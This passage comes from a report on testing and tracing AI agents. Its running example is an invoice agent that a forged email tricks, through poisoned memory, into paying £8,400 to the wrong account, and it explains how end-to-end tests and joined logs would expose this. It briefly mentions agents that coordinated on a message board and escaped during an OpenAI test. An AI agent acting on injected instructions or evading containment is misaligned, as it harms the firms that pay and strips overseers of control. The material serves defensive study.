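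TITO sorts its findings by MAESTRO layer, which is some evidence that layers can support a search across layers. But it examines only the lowest three of MAESTRO's seven layers in any depth, which excludes the infrastructure layer, where the invoice agent's payment credential belongs. The tool's developers wrote the post, and they don't report how many of the tool's findings were false alarms.

### Testing the whole agent

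In an end-to-end test, the tester gives the complete agent realistic inputs and checks the result. For the invoice agent, the tester would connect a copy to a pretend bank, send it a forged change of bank details, start a new session, send a genuine invoice and see which account received the money. The test would expose the theft without anyone needing to decide which layer was at fault. A test with a Japanese invoice would also expose the confusion of yen with pounds.

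The tester has to think of the scenario first, including the gap between the two sessions. STPA is a good source of scenarios because every unsafe control action it identifies can become a test.

Results also depend on how strong the attack is. When Ouyang and Hou ran their six banking tests with a standard attack and no defence, only one attack succeeded, but all six succeeded with the more vulnerable setup. A firm that ran only the standard version might conclude that its agent hardly needed protection.

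The number of tests grows quickly, because a result for one combination of parts may not hold for another. A firm choosing among three models, two harnesses and two memory systems has 12 possible agents. Testing each one on 40 scenarios, with ten repeats of each scenario, would take 4,800 runs. Most firms would do better to choose one agent on other grounds and test it thoroughly.

They would also have to keep testing it. A provider can update a model without telling its customers, so Darapaneni and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of tests on a schedule and comparing the results with earlier ones. This works well for detecting change, but it is a poor way to measure resistance to attack because attackers invent methods the tests don't cover. Willison concludes from the study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that fixed example attacks are almost useless for evaluating defences.

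### Records that join the layers

Most systems keep separate logs for the model, the memory and the tools. A joined trace puts the relevant facts about one action in a single record. In the version by Darapaneni and colleagues, that record includes the documents the system retrieved, the versions of the model and its instructions, the memory entries the system read or wrote, the tool it called, the permission that allowed the call and the name of anyone who approved it.

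For the £8,400 payment, such a record would show that the account number came from a memory entry, that the entry came from an email on 3 March, and that the credential allowed payment to any account. An investigator would see both contributing conditions on one page, which public incident reports rarely allow.

The firm could also use the records before any money is lost. A simple query could list upcoming payments to accounts that were changed by email in the past two months and that nobody has confirmed. Xing and Lin recommend shared monitoring of this kind because some anomalies are visible only when several layers are viewed together. They offer it as a direction for research and report no results.

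Limited evidence suggests that joined records help trace errors to the right component. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated 600 wrong answers from a document-reading assistant, each with a planted cause. Their rule attributed the error to retrieval if the retrieved documents lacked the necessary facts, and to the model if the documents contained the facts but the answer contradicted them. The rule identified the planted cause 91% of the time. But each answer had only one planted cause, so the simulation doesn't show how well the records would reveal two causes acting together.

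Complete records create a privacy problem because they are a new store of personal information. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest keeping the structure of each record for as long as the law requires, but replacing most of the text with a coded fingerprint and deleting the remaining text sooner. But if the firm deleted the text of the forged email before the real supplier noticed a missing payment, an investigator would know which message had changed the account number but might not be able to read it.

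A trace also shows that the agent read an entry, but not whether the entry changed what the agent did. Someone still has to look at the trace and understand it. OpenAI's responders had evidence of the agents' message board days before the escape but let the test continue.

Combination rules, data tracking and joined records can also fail together, because all three depend on knowing where a memory entry came from. If the mailbox tool drops the sender's address and the memory marks every entry as a company record, the entry doesn't count as untrustworthy input under the Rule of Two, the tracker doesn't link it to an untrusted source, and the trace ends at the firm's own database. An end-to-end test with a forged email would still show the money going to the wrong account, because the test doesn't rely on those labels.
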